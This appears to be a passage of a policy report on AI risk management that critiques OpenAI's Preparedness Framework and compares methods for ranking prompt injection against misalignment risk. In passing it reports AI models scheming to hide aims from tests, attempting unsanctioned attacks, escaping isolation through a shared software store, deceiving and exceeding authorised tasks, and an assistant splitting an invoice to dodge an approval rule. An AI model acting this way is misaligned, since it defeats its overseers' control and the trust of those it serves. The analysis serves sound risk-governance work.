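Requiring risks to be measurable favours those that already have tests. Cybersecurity had decades of exercises and known flaws to draw on, so OpenAI could write a threshold for it and then spend money on determining whether a model met it. Risks without good tests go into a Research Category, where OpenAI promises work but sets no deadline. The gap can then grow, because a threshold gives a company a reason to pay for better tests. How measurable a risk is may also have little to do with how dangerous it is, since a model's hidden aim is no less harmful when nobody knows how to detect it.

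A second criticism concerns the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI never stated what level of assurance would be enough. "Sufficiently minimizing" a risk is the right aim at any level of danger, so the phrase doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. It was particularly doubtful about the second and third of OpenAI's five claims, on values and on instructions, because OpenAI proposed to support them largely by watching how models behave. A scheming model might take catastrophic actions too rarely for one to appear in a test.

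The arithmetic supports that doubt. If a model misbehaves independently with probability p in each run, a tester who sees no misbehaviour in n runs can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Showing that a model misbehaves less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without misbehaviour. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which would not be true of a scheming model.

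GPT-6 Astra's results show how misleading a clean score on one test can be. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with bait that would let a model attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without the public product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That same month, the AI Security Institute found that Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol in the institute's own simulations. Both findings may be accurate, because the tests were different, but a developer could not have judged from either one alone whether Astra was safe to use.

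OpenAI partly answers the criticism about assurance. For each safeguard, it commits to choosing a measure of effectiveness and a level the safeguard must reach, and to reporting the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. But the framework doesn't state those levels, and the group only advises. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group, though the board can reverse its decision. The staffing of this work is also disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insists that the team remains.

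The best defence of the measurability criterion is that a rule can't constrain a company if nobody can measure whether the company has followed it. Suppose a framework forbade the release of any model with "dangerous hidden aims" but gave no test for them. A company under commercial pressure could always decide that its model had none, and nobody could show otherwise. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a similar problem. It called for dependable evidence that a model would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to, but did not explain what evidence would count. The critic of the 2025 version found that sentence very frustrating for this reason.

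The two criticisms are therefore in some tension, because stating a level of assurance takes more measurement, while setting thresholds for poorly understood risks means accepting less. A developer can ease the tension by requiring controls unless it can rule a risk out, instead of waiting for evidence that the risk is present. OpenAI did so on 7 August, when it tightened Astra's controls because it could not rule out Critical capability, three weeks before it had evidence that the model was Critical. DeepMind's misalignment levels use the same wording. Such a rule can apply to a risk that nobody can measure precisely, but if no possible test could rule the risk out, the rule would stop all development, and a company would probably reinterpret it before obeying it. Somebody still has to decide what evidence is enough to rule a risk out.

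Evidence of bad behaviour is easier to act on. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Present-day misbehaviour of this kind is evidently measurable enough to stop a release, even without a published threshold. But OpenAI's framework gives no pass mark for alignment, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short, or whether the company would apply the same standard to a model it needed more urgently. A pass would not have settled the question of long-term misalignment either, because a model that hid its aims well would also have passed.

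Safety cases might allow a developer to weigh such evidence without a single score, but Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the method will carry over easily to advanced AI. An engineer first draws a boundary around the system and describes its operating conditions. If the boundary is too small, the safety case will miss some risks. The agents in July got out through a shared software store, which an assessment of only the isolated computers could have missed. Long also notes that safety engineers usually concentrate on harm from intended use and leave adversaries aside. A developer that did the same could produce a careful safety case about misalignment that doesn't cover an attacker's email.

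## Can the two risks be ranked on one scale?

A company with one safety budget has to decide how much to spend on a safety case about misalignment and how much on stopping prompt injection, such as hostile instructions in emails. The choice would be easier if it could put both risks on the same scale. Risk specialists have several methods for this, but all of them are hard to apply to these two risks. Prompt injection is frequent and well measured, and each incident does fairly little damage. A disaster caused by misalignment would be rare, enormous and unprecedented.

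### Expected loss

The most direct method is to compare expected losses, which means multiplying the probability of each harm by its size. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a large company suffers 20 prompt injections a year at an average cost of $200,000, for an expected annual loss of $4 million. It could spend $1 million on safeguards that prevent 60% of this loss, saving $2.4 million. Or it could spend the $1 million on work that cuts the probability of a $10 billion misalignment disaster by a fifth. If the disaster's yearly probability without this work is p, the expected saving is p × $10 billion × 0.2, or p × $2 billion.

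The two purchases save the same amount when p is 0.12%, which is about one disaster in 830 years.

| Yearly probability of the disaster | Expected yearly loss from it | Saved by $1 million on misalignment | Saved by $1 million on injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 million | $0.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 0.12% | $12 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| 1% | $100 million | $20 million | $2.4 million |

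The smaller risk can be the better one to spend money on. Misalignment has the larger expected loss at any probability above 0.04%, but between 0.04% and 0.12% the injection safeguards still prevent more loss, because they prevent 60% of the loss from injection, while spending on misalignment prevents 20% of the loss from misalignment.

The best use of the second million may also differ from the best use of the first. The injection safeguards leave $1.6 million of yearly losses. If another million prevented 60% of those, it would save $960,000, less than it cost. At a disaster probability of 0.08%, the company should buy the injection safeguards first and then spend its second million on misalignment, which would save $1.6 million.

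The weak point is p, because nobody has a record of misalignment disasters to count, and the expert estimates of extinction risk concern a far worse outcome, usually over a much longer period. If the two people whose assumptions about loss of control led them to 11% and 0.5% had both meant a $10 billion disaster within 50 years, their yearly probabilities would be about 0.23% and 0.01%. The first would expect to save $4.7 million by spending on misalignment and the second $0.2 million, so they would rank the two risks in opposite orders for funding even if they agreed on every figure for injection.

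Averaging the guesses doesn't help much, because the company would mostly be acting on the opinion of its most worried adviser. The mean of the three probabilities in the table is about 0.38%, which gives a saving of $7.5 million, but nearly 90% of that comes from the highest guess.

It is also a guess that $1 million cuts the probability by a fifth. If it cut the probability by only a twentieth, the two purchases would be equal in value at p = 0.48%. The company can check its injection safeguards by counting incidents the following year, but it has no comparable way to tell whether p has fallen from 0.12% to 0.096%.

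The result also depends on whose losses count. A company worth $500 million can't lose $10 billion, so most of the damage would fall on other people. If it counted only its own loss, it would prefer the injection safeguards unless p were above 2.4%. A government counting everyone's losses would use the original threshold of 0.12%.

### The risk matrix

Many organisations avoid estimating p by using a risk matrix. They rate each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, multiply the two ratings, and deal with the highest products first. The company might give prompt injection 5 for likelihood, because it happens every few weeks, and 2 for severity, which makes 10. The misalignment disaster would get 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, which makes 5, so injection is twice as important on this measure.

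If the lowest likelihood rating covers every probability up to 1% a year, the disaster scores 5 at all three probabilities in the table. Yet the saving from work on misalignment ranges from a twelfth of the saving on injection to more than eight times as much. At 1%, the disaster's expected loss is 25 times that of injection, but its score is only half of injection's.

This happens because the ratings only put risks in order. A loss of $10 billion is 50,000 times a loss of $200,000, but a rating of 5 is only two and a half times a rating of 2. The score also depends on what the company decides to rate. If it rated a year of injections instead of a single one, the $4 million loss might get a severity rating of 3, which would raise the score from 10 to 15.

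*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) criticises the mathematics of such tables. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and it can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Matrices do worst when common hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Cox found that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Prompt injection and a misalignment disaster fit this pattern closely. Cox also concluded that organisations can't allocate resources effectively using a matrix's categories.

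*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the ratings with numerical ranges and probability distributions. A simpler fix would be to make each step on both scales represent a factor of ten and add the ratings instead of multiplying them. But the company would then need several likelihood ratings below 1%, and choosing between them would again require guessing p.

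According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), the EU code of practice lets developers express a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, or in another adequate format. One of the code's examples combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. A developer could describe loss of control that way whether it put the probability at 0.01% or 1%.

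### Vulnerability scores

Security teams already rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker could reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access or help it needs, and how much it would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. It measures how severe a flaw is but not how often attackers exploit it.

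In March 2026, Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced a version of this for AI agents. OWASP calculates the score in four steps:

1. Score the underlying flaw with CVSS version 4.0.
2. Rate ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools, memory and ability to modify itself, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each, and add up the ratings.
3. Calculate an uplift: (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ratings ÷ 10) × a threat multiplier. The multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.
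4. Add the uplift to the CVSS score, then multiply by 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, or 0.67 if they are strong.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1. The agent's features add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. The final score without safeguards is 7.1, which moves the flaw from "low" to "high". OWASP advises organisations in this position to restrict the agent, for example by reducing its autonomy or shortening its memory, because most of the risk comes from the agent's powers rather than the flaw.

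This is useful advice about prompt injection, but the method is much harder to apply to misalignment. A CVSS score depends partly on what access an attacker needs, and no attacker was involved when the small firm's assistant split an invoice to avoid the approval rule. A scorer would have to treat the model as the attacker. The lower multiplier for theoretical flaws is also a problem. The attack on the online assistant would score 4.7, or "medium", if nobody had demonstrated it. An organisation can reasonably give less weight to an ordinary software flaw until somebody shows that it can be exploited, but the first demonstration of permanent loss of control would come too late to be useful.

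The scale also puts severe risks within a narrow range. Seven of OWASP's ten examples score at least 9. Using a faked identity to extort a chief executive scores 9.3, and causing an agent to shut down a city's water supply scores 9.2. OWASP tells users to ignore differences within a severity band, so these two count as equal. A $10 billion disaster could score at most 10. OWASP also says the distances between scores have no fixed meaning, so the company can't divide a fall in the score by the cost of a safeguard to find out what its $1 million would buy.

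### Models built from scenarios

A quantitative risk model replaces one large guess with several smaller ones. Researchers choose a scenario, break it into a chain of events, and estimate the frequency or probability of each event without AI. They then use evidence such as models' test scores to estimate how AI changes each figure, and combine the estimates to find how much risk AI adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies heavily on historical frequencies for the estimates without AI and has experts review every scenario. To check that one reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, was paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, in a field with many past cases.

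Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have used this approach to build nine models of cybersecurity risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents the scenarios as Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others. It then draws random samples from these networks to get a range of results.

The company in the example could do something similar for prompt injection. Its 20 incidents might come from 4,000 hostile emails a year, of which 0.5% succeed. If it was unsure of both figures, it could use ranges, such as 2,000 to 8,000 emails and success rates of 0.2% to 1%. That would give 4 to 80 incidents, or $0.8 million to $16 million a year. Even a familiar risk can therefore be uncertain by a factor of 20. But the company can narrow this range by counting suspicious emails or testing its agent, and it can use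 the model to help decide which to do first.

Loss of control has no historical frequency. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that this risk has no "baseline" either, since AI systems can't escape human control in a world without AI. A modeller could still estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities that systems become capable enough, that they have persistent unwanted aims, and that correction fails. But each number would be an opinion, and the probabilities aren't independent, because a more capable system is probably harder to correct. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that modellers may have to question experts systematically where data are missing, but note that researchers have done little to establish how well this works for frontier AI.

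*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure or a much-discussed theoretical risk. Misalignment has fit both descriptions since July 2026. The paper favours Bayesian methods, in which an expert starts with an estimate and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Suppose the company puts the yearly probability of the disaster at 0.05%, then sees a test result that is three times as likely in a year when the disaster will happen as in a year when it won't. Its estimate should rise to about 0.15%, which is enough to put misalignment first. A company that started at 0.001% would reach only 0.003% and wouldn't change its budget, so evidence of this strength matters only to those whose estimates were already close to the point where the ranking changes.

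The same paper describes five levels of analysis, ranging from identifying only the worst case to producing a set of curves that show the probability of each amount of harm and how confident the modellers are in that probability. These curves contain information that an expected loss leaves out. If the misalignment disaster has a yearly probability of 0.04%, it and prompt injection both have an expected loss of $4 million a year. But injection costs the company roughly that much every year, which it can pay out of its ordinary budget. The disaster costs nothing in most years and $10 billion about once in 2,500 years, a loss that would probably destroy the company.

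### Asking experts to rank

Experts can also rank risks without giving probabilities. OWASP did this for its 2026 list of the top ten risks in applications built on language models, which is separate from its list for agents. Cyber Security News reports that a vote among practitioners counted for about 75% of the ranking, and a collection of 7,714 incidents for the other 25%.

Prompt injection ranked first in OWASP's top ten, as it had in the previous two editions. Yet it would not have made the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. This is plausible, but people could use the same argument to defend a high rank for almost any risk with few recorded incidents, including misalignment.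 Comparing losses at companies with strong and weak defences would be a better test.

OWASP's point also applies to the expected-loss example, because the company's 20 incidents are the ones that got past its existing defences. If the company cut those defences because its losses looked small, the losses could grow.

Expert judgement and the incident record were closer on "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. This risk rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by OWASP (2026), described it as the risk on which the two match most clearly.

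An agenda published in July 2026 ranked possible projects instead of risks. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 experts in stages. They interviewed five, drew up a list of 60 projects, and then held a workshop where 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take. The researchers also counted existing efforts that they could find in public sources. By the end they had 68 projects, and for each they calculated:

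cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. The formula assumes that all efforts towards the same goal contribute equally, so a project loses value quickly if others are already working on it. The two measures produced very different rankings, as these six projects show:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
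| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Provable prevention of specific actions by unaligned AI | 35.20 | 0.03 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Threat models of AI attacking the systems that host it | 29.13 | 0.65 |
| Hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The resource hub ranked first for cost-effectiveness, although the experts considered it far less important than the other projects here. Work on agents did well on both published top-ten lists, but the lists mostly included different agent projects. Permission frameworks, which govern what agents may do to outside systems, ranked third for importance but were not on the cost-effectiveness list. The risk management framework for agents ranked tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. The threat models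 ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness and were not on the importance list.

Small changes in opinion could have altered the order of the projects. Gekker and colleagues converted the 1-to-5 ratings into scores of −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to reflect the descriptions they had given the experts, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. If all 14 experts rated a project and one changed a 4 to a 5, its average would rise by 6.4 points, about half the gap between the first and last projects on the importance list. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that their groups were small.

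The agenda's rankings are a weaker guide to how prompt injection compares with misalignment than they might seem, because many of the projects could help with both. The experts scored the threat-model project as work on a model that attacks its host "at the direction of an attacker", meaning a hijacked model. The summary for readers leaves out the attacker, so they could easily take the project's fifth place as a judgement about misalignment.

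Some of the researchers also stand to gain from the recommendations, as they disclose. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers and governments, and Lahav and Nevo own shares in it. The agenda recommends specifications for security tests, audits of AI companies and new security standards, all of which could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's staff also helped to design the interviews and the workshop. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring agents and could benefit from the recommendations on agent monitoring. The research organisation RAND had independent reviewers who knew about these interests check whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The experts may have scored honestly, but a funder should look for other support before relying on the rankings.

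### Sorting risks by the response they need

The World Internet Conference published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026, with contributors from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei and universities including Cambridge. The report sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences rather than trying to put them all in a single order. It bases urgency on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. It bases the rating of consequences on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.

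The report treats criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing risks. It recommends rapid response and containment for urgent harms whose individual effects are fairly local. Effects on employment, education and people's judgement accumulate over time, so they call for long-term monitoring and early adjustment. Catastrophic risks, including loss of control, could be severe, but their triggers and likelihood remain uncertain. For harm that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends tests before deployment, capability thresholds set in advance, and ways for people to take over or shut the system down. Everything else can go through routine management.

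The small firm's £4,000 loss would count as an urgent but local harm, and the firm should respond by stopping the payments and warning others about the email. That response would be useless against permanent loss of control, which people would have to prevent. The scheme therefore makes it clear that neither kind of safeguard can replace the other, which a single score would not show.

Disagreements about misalignment also affect where people place it in the scheme, which reserves its strictest precautions for risks that are both grave and urgent. Someone who expects decades of warning before loss of control would call it grave but not urgent, and the scheme would then recommend monitoring. The World Internet Conference sets no numerical thresholds for gravity or urgency, so people can't use the scheme to settle which view is right. The scheme does recommend regular review, since a risk that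 once appeared only in controlled tests may start to appear in the real world.

### Which decisions each method can support

A company that releases AI models also has to decide whether their combined risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from other industries under which an organisation may accept a new risk if it reduces other risks by at least as much. Suppose a new model raises the yearly probability of the $10 billion disaster by 0.02 percentage points, which adds $2 million to the expected loss, but comes with an injection filter that saves $2.4 million. The company could release the model under this principle. Many people would object that the disaster would also harm people who don't benefit from the filter. Ziosi and colleagues consider it unresolved how developers should add up such different risks, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model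 unacceptable.

None of the methods can settle that question, but each is useful for a narrower decision.

| Method | Decision it can support | Decision it can't support for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | Which risks a team should examine more closely | How to divide money between them |
| CVSS and OWASP's agent score | Which flaws in an agent to deal with first, and whether to restrict the agent or repair the flaw | Whether any of those flaws matters more than loss of control |
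| Expected loss | How much to spend on injection, and what probability of disaster would justify spending on misalignment instead | Whether the real probability is that high |
| Scenario model | Which uncertain figure to measure next, and which safeguards against known attacks are worth their cost | How likely loss of control is, without relying on opinion |
| Expert ranking | Which projects to put on a shortlist | How to split a budget when the experts are few or have a stake in the result |
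| Sorting by response | What kind of safeguard a risk needs, and when it has to be in place | How much of each safeguard to buy |

Only expected loss and scenario models can put a price on both risks, and for misalignment they require a probability that nobody can measure. The company can partly get around this by asking its advisers only whether the yearly probability of the disaster is above or below 0.12%. If one says 0.3% and another says 5%, they disagree widely, but the company should still fund misalignment work first. If one says 0.01% and the other 1%, the company will need some other way to decide.

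## What should come first when the probabilities are unknown?

A company whose advisers put the yearly chance of a misalignment disaster anywhere from 0.01% to 1% still has to decide how to spend its safety budget. Governments face the same problem when they write laws and fund research. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks takes time to collect. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

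The term dates from the report's first edition, in January 2025. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to frontier risks because they think the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest. They consider the evidence robust for cybersecurity vulnerabilities and for harm from AI-generated media, but they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. They used only evidence published before December 2025, so their judgement that current systems couldn't yet cause loss of control predates the July incidents. They make no policy recommendations, so they don't say what should come first.

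### The case for present threats

Prompt injection and tool misuse harm victims a company can identify. If the company tightens its assistant's permissions, it can find out within weeks whether fewer attacks succeed, and if they don't, customers know whom to blame. Testers can also attack these safeguards before anyone relies on them. By contrast, a company could pay for a safeguard against loss of control for ten years without finding out that it was useless.

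This argument assumes that the long-run danger either is very unlikely or will come with enough warning. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of this assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory.

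Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero but further research might settle it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. The chance of a nuclear war is different, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet.

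Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a policy guided only by existing evidence will neglect harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and engineers disregarded safety warnings partly because of that record. A model with hidden aims could build an equally good record. People can also carry trust over from an older system to a newer one, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it gave its July agents the same internet access as earlier models.

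Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine the inside of a model, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add safeguards outside the model. This is a reasonable reply if those methods work on more capable systems. But developing them takes money, so the reply supports spending at least some on long-run misalignment now.

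### The case for long-run misalignment

The small firm can recover from losing £4,000, but permanent loss of control is irreversible by definition. Safeguards against it may take years to invent. If few people are working on them, an extra researcher may also achieve more there than on a crowded problem. Shah and colleagues compare severe AI risks to the Manhattan Project worry that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. The scientists had to rule that out by calculation because they couldn't test it by setting off a bomb.

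There is also a political argument for putting long-run risk first. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, warns that politicians may delay precautions without justification when they would have to pay now for benefits in the distant future. Victims of present attacks can complain to a company or vote against a government, but people whom a disaster might harm in 20 years have much less influence. Deliberately prioritizing long-run risk could correct a bias against it.

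Early work is valuable only if it still applies to the systems that eventually become dangerous. Shah and colleagues concede that researchers may study safeguards that turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. They also note that premature rules can reduce a technology's benefits without making it safer. Their example is airline deregulation in the United States, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

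They would work now on long-run risks that foreseeable systems could cause, such as a misaligned model sabotaging the AI research it is helping with. They would defer risks that depend on capabilities no foreseeable system has, such as a system whose goals change because it learns powerful new concepts while in use. They expect warning of the deferred risks, since capabilities rarely jump without a jump in computing power or research effort. But they also think AI could greatly speed up AI research, which would shorten the warning. They would then need AI to speed up safety research as well.

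The claim that few people work on the problem is also open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety research already concentrates too much on what models could do and too little on how attackers actually use them. A funder should therefore count the people working on a particular problem, such as detecting hidden aims, rather than everyone in the field. It should also ask why the number is small, because researchers may be avoiding a problem that nobody knows how to make progress on.

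### Starting before the danger is clear

The longer a safeguard takes to build, the more likely the danger is to arrive before it is ready. Suppose, for illustration, that a danger has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, and that the safeguard takes three years to build. The chance that the danger comes first is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If work starts a year later, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

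Now suppose the safeguard is a software patch that takes three weeks. At the same 5% a year, the chance that the danger comes before the patch is ready is about 0.3%. Starting a year late would raise this to about 5.3%, so the delay adds roughly as much risk as it did for the slower safeguard. But if the danger gives a year's notice, the company can wait for that notice before starting the patch and still finish with eleven months to spare. If it waited for the same notice before starting the three-year safeguard, it would finish two years late.

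Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, but a company can often remove an unnecessary permission or close one route for stealing data within weeks, so it can respond to many new attacks as they appear. It can't count on adding a safeguard against loss of control that quickly if researchers have yet to invent it.

Waiting can still be the better choice if it improves the safeguard. Suppose a safeguard started today has a 50% chance of working, which gives the company about a 43% chance of having a working safeguard before the danger arrives. Starting a year later would give the same 43% chance if the extra evidence raised the safeguard's chance of working to about 53%. That is a modest improvement, so someone who expects to learn a lot about advanced AI in the next year could reasonably prefer to wait. However, the company could also start now with the parts it is surest about and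 learn from the work itself.

The constant 5% is another simplification. If today's systems can't cause the danger, a year's delay now does little harm. If the probability rises as models improve, later delays will do more harm than the example suggests.

### Rules that don't need agreed probabilities

Decision theorists have developed rules for choosing when probabilities are unknown. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe a first step that almost everyone accepts, which is to discard any option if another does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. For example, the company shouldn't buy an email filter if another at the same price blocks more attacks. But this step won't eliminate either injection safeguards or misalignment research, since each could turn out to be the better purchase.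 Dominitz and Manski say there are reasonable rules for choosing among the remaining options, but no single best one.

Under the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, scientific uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article, applies this principle to AI. On a strong reading, developers would have to prove that a product is safe before selling it, because they have most of the information about its dangers. The article concedes that this reading lacks sufficient international support. A weaker reading allows governments to restrict a product without conclusive evidence but doesn't require them to.

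The strong reading would put misalignment first, because no developer can yet prove that a far more capable model would let people correct it. The weak reading would allow the company to spend money on misalignment without proof of danger, but does not specify how much.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that strong precaution "leads in no direction at all" because every choice creates a risk, including the choice to do nothing. Suppose a hospital moves its security staff from work on prompt injection to work on misalignment. Attackers might then hijack the AI agents that handle patients' records. If the staff keep working on prompt injection, the hospital may be unprepared for a misaligned agent. If the hospital stops using agents, some patients may wait longer for treatment. Someone could oppose any of these choices in the name of precaution.

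One way to narrow the principle is to apply it only to catastrophes. *Laws of Fear*, also by Sunstein, supports the maximin rule when outcomes could be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to them. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which favours work on loss of control. But Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* warns against eliminating the worst case if doing so would be very costly, give up large benefits or create new risks. Those objections are much stronger against a ban on advanced AI than against another $1 million for misalignment research. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification, especially if less restrictive measures could work.

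**Minimising the worst regret.** Regret is the difference between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved in the same situation. The company would work out the largest regret each option could cause and choose the option with the smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, though the two lead to the same choice only in special cases.

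The company from the earlier example has $1 million to spend. The table uses that example's yearly savings for disaster probabilities of 0.01% and 1%, with the simplifying assumption that half the money buys half the saving.

| How the company spends $1 million | Saving if the probability is 0.01% | Saving if it is 1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on injection | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $17.6 million |
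| Half on each | $1.3 million | $11.2 million | $8.8 million |
| 11% on injection, 89% on misalignment | $0.4 million | $18.0 million | $2.0 million |
| All on misalignment | $0.2 million | $20 million | $2.2 million |

Under this rule, the company would spend 89% on misalignment and keep some money for injection, because it would also regret ignoring a known problem if the disaster turned out to be very unlikely. Under maximin, it would spend everything on misalignment, since its losses are greatest if the probability is 1%.

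The rule's weakness is that the result depends on the most extreme figures the company takes seriously. If the highest plausible probability of misalignment were 0.2% instead of 1%, misalignment would get only 42% of the money, and at 10% it would get 99%. The company doesn't have to say how likely each figure is, but it still has to decide which figures to include, and its most worried adviser again has great influence.

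*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 model structures from published research and looked for the climate policy with the smallest maximum regret across a range of futures. The company has no comparable collection of tested models for loss of control.

The company could also favour steps it can reverse, such as giving an agent access to one department before the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies that should help whichever view of AI is right, including early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. These are good places to start, but they may leave part of the budget unspent without settling who gets it.

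Some choices also keep one option open by closing another. A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), so keeping the weights private preserves the option to withdraw it. But Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open releases, partly because they let defenders use the models and help prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. Waiting can also close options. If a safeguard takes three years to build, a company that puts it off may lose the chance to have it in time.

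Casper and colleagues argue that missing evidence can be a reason to act, as long as the action produces evidence. They want governments to make it easier to identify and study AI risks before settling on stricter rules, and they list 15 regulatory goals for doing so. People who disagree about the danger can still agree to investigate it. Narayanan and Kapoor are far more sceptical about catastrophic misalignment, but they also support "evidence-seeking policies".

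Suppose the company could pay an extra $300,000 for a study that reliably showed, before it spent the $1 million, whether the probability of disaster was 0.01% or 1%. It would then choose correctly, and its largest regret would fall from about $2 million to the study's $300,000 cost. No such study exists, partly because a model that hid its aims well could pass the tests. Research can also become an excuse for delay. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to put off regulation. The company should therefore decide in advance when a study will end and how it will act on the results. If no plausible result would change its spending, the study isn't worth buying for this decision.

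### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some people want present threats to come first because they think warnings about catastrophe distract from them. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how people assess extreme risks in public, discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Researchers can test part of the claim that these warnings are a distraction.

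For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing wouldn't differ much between groups.

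Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much impact they would have, depending on the experiment. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

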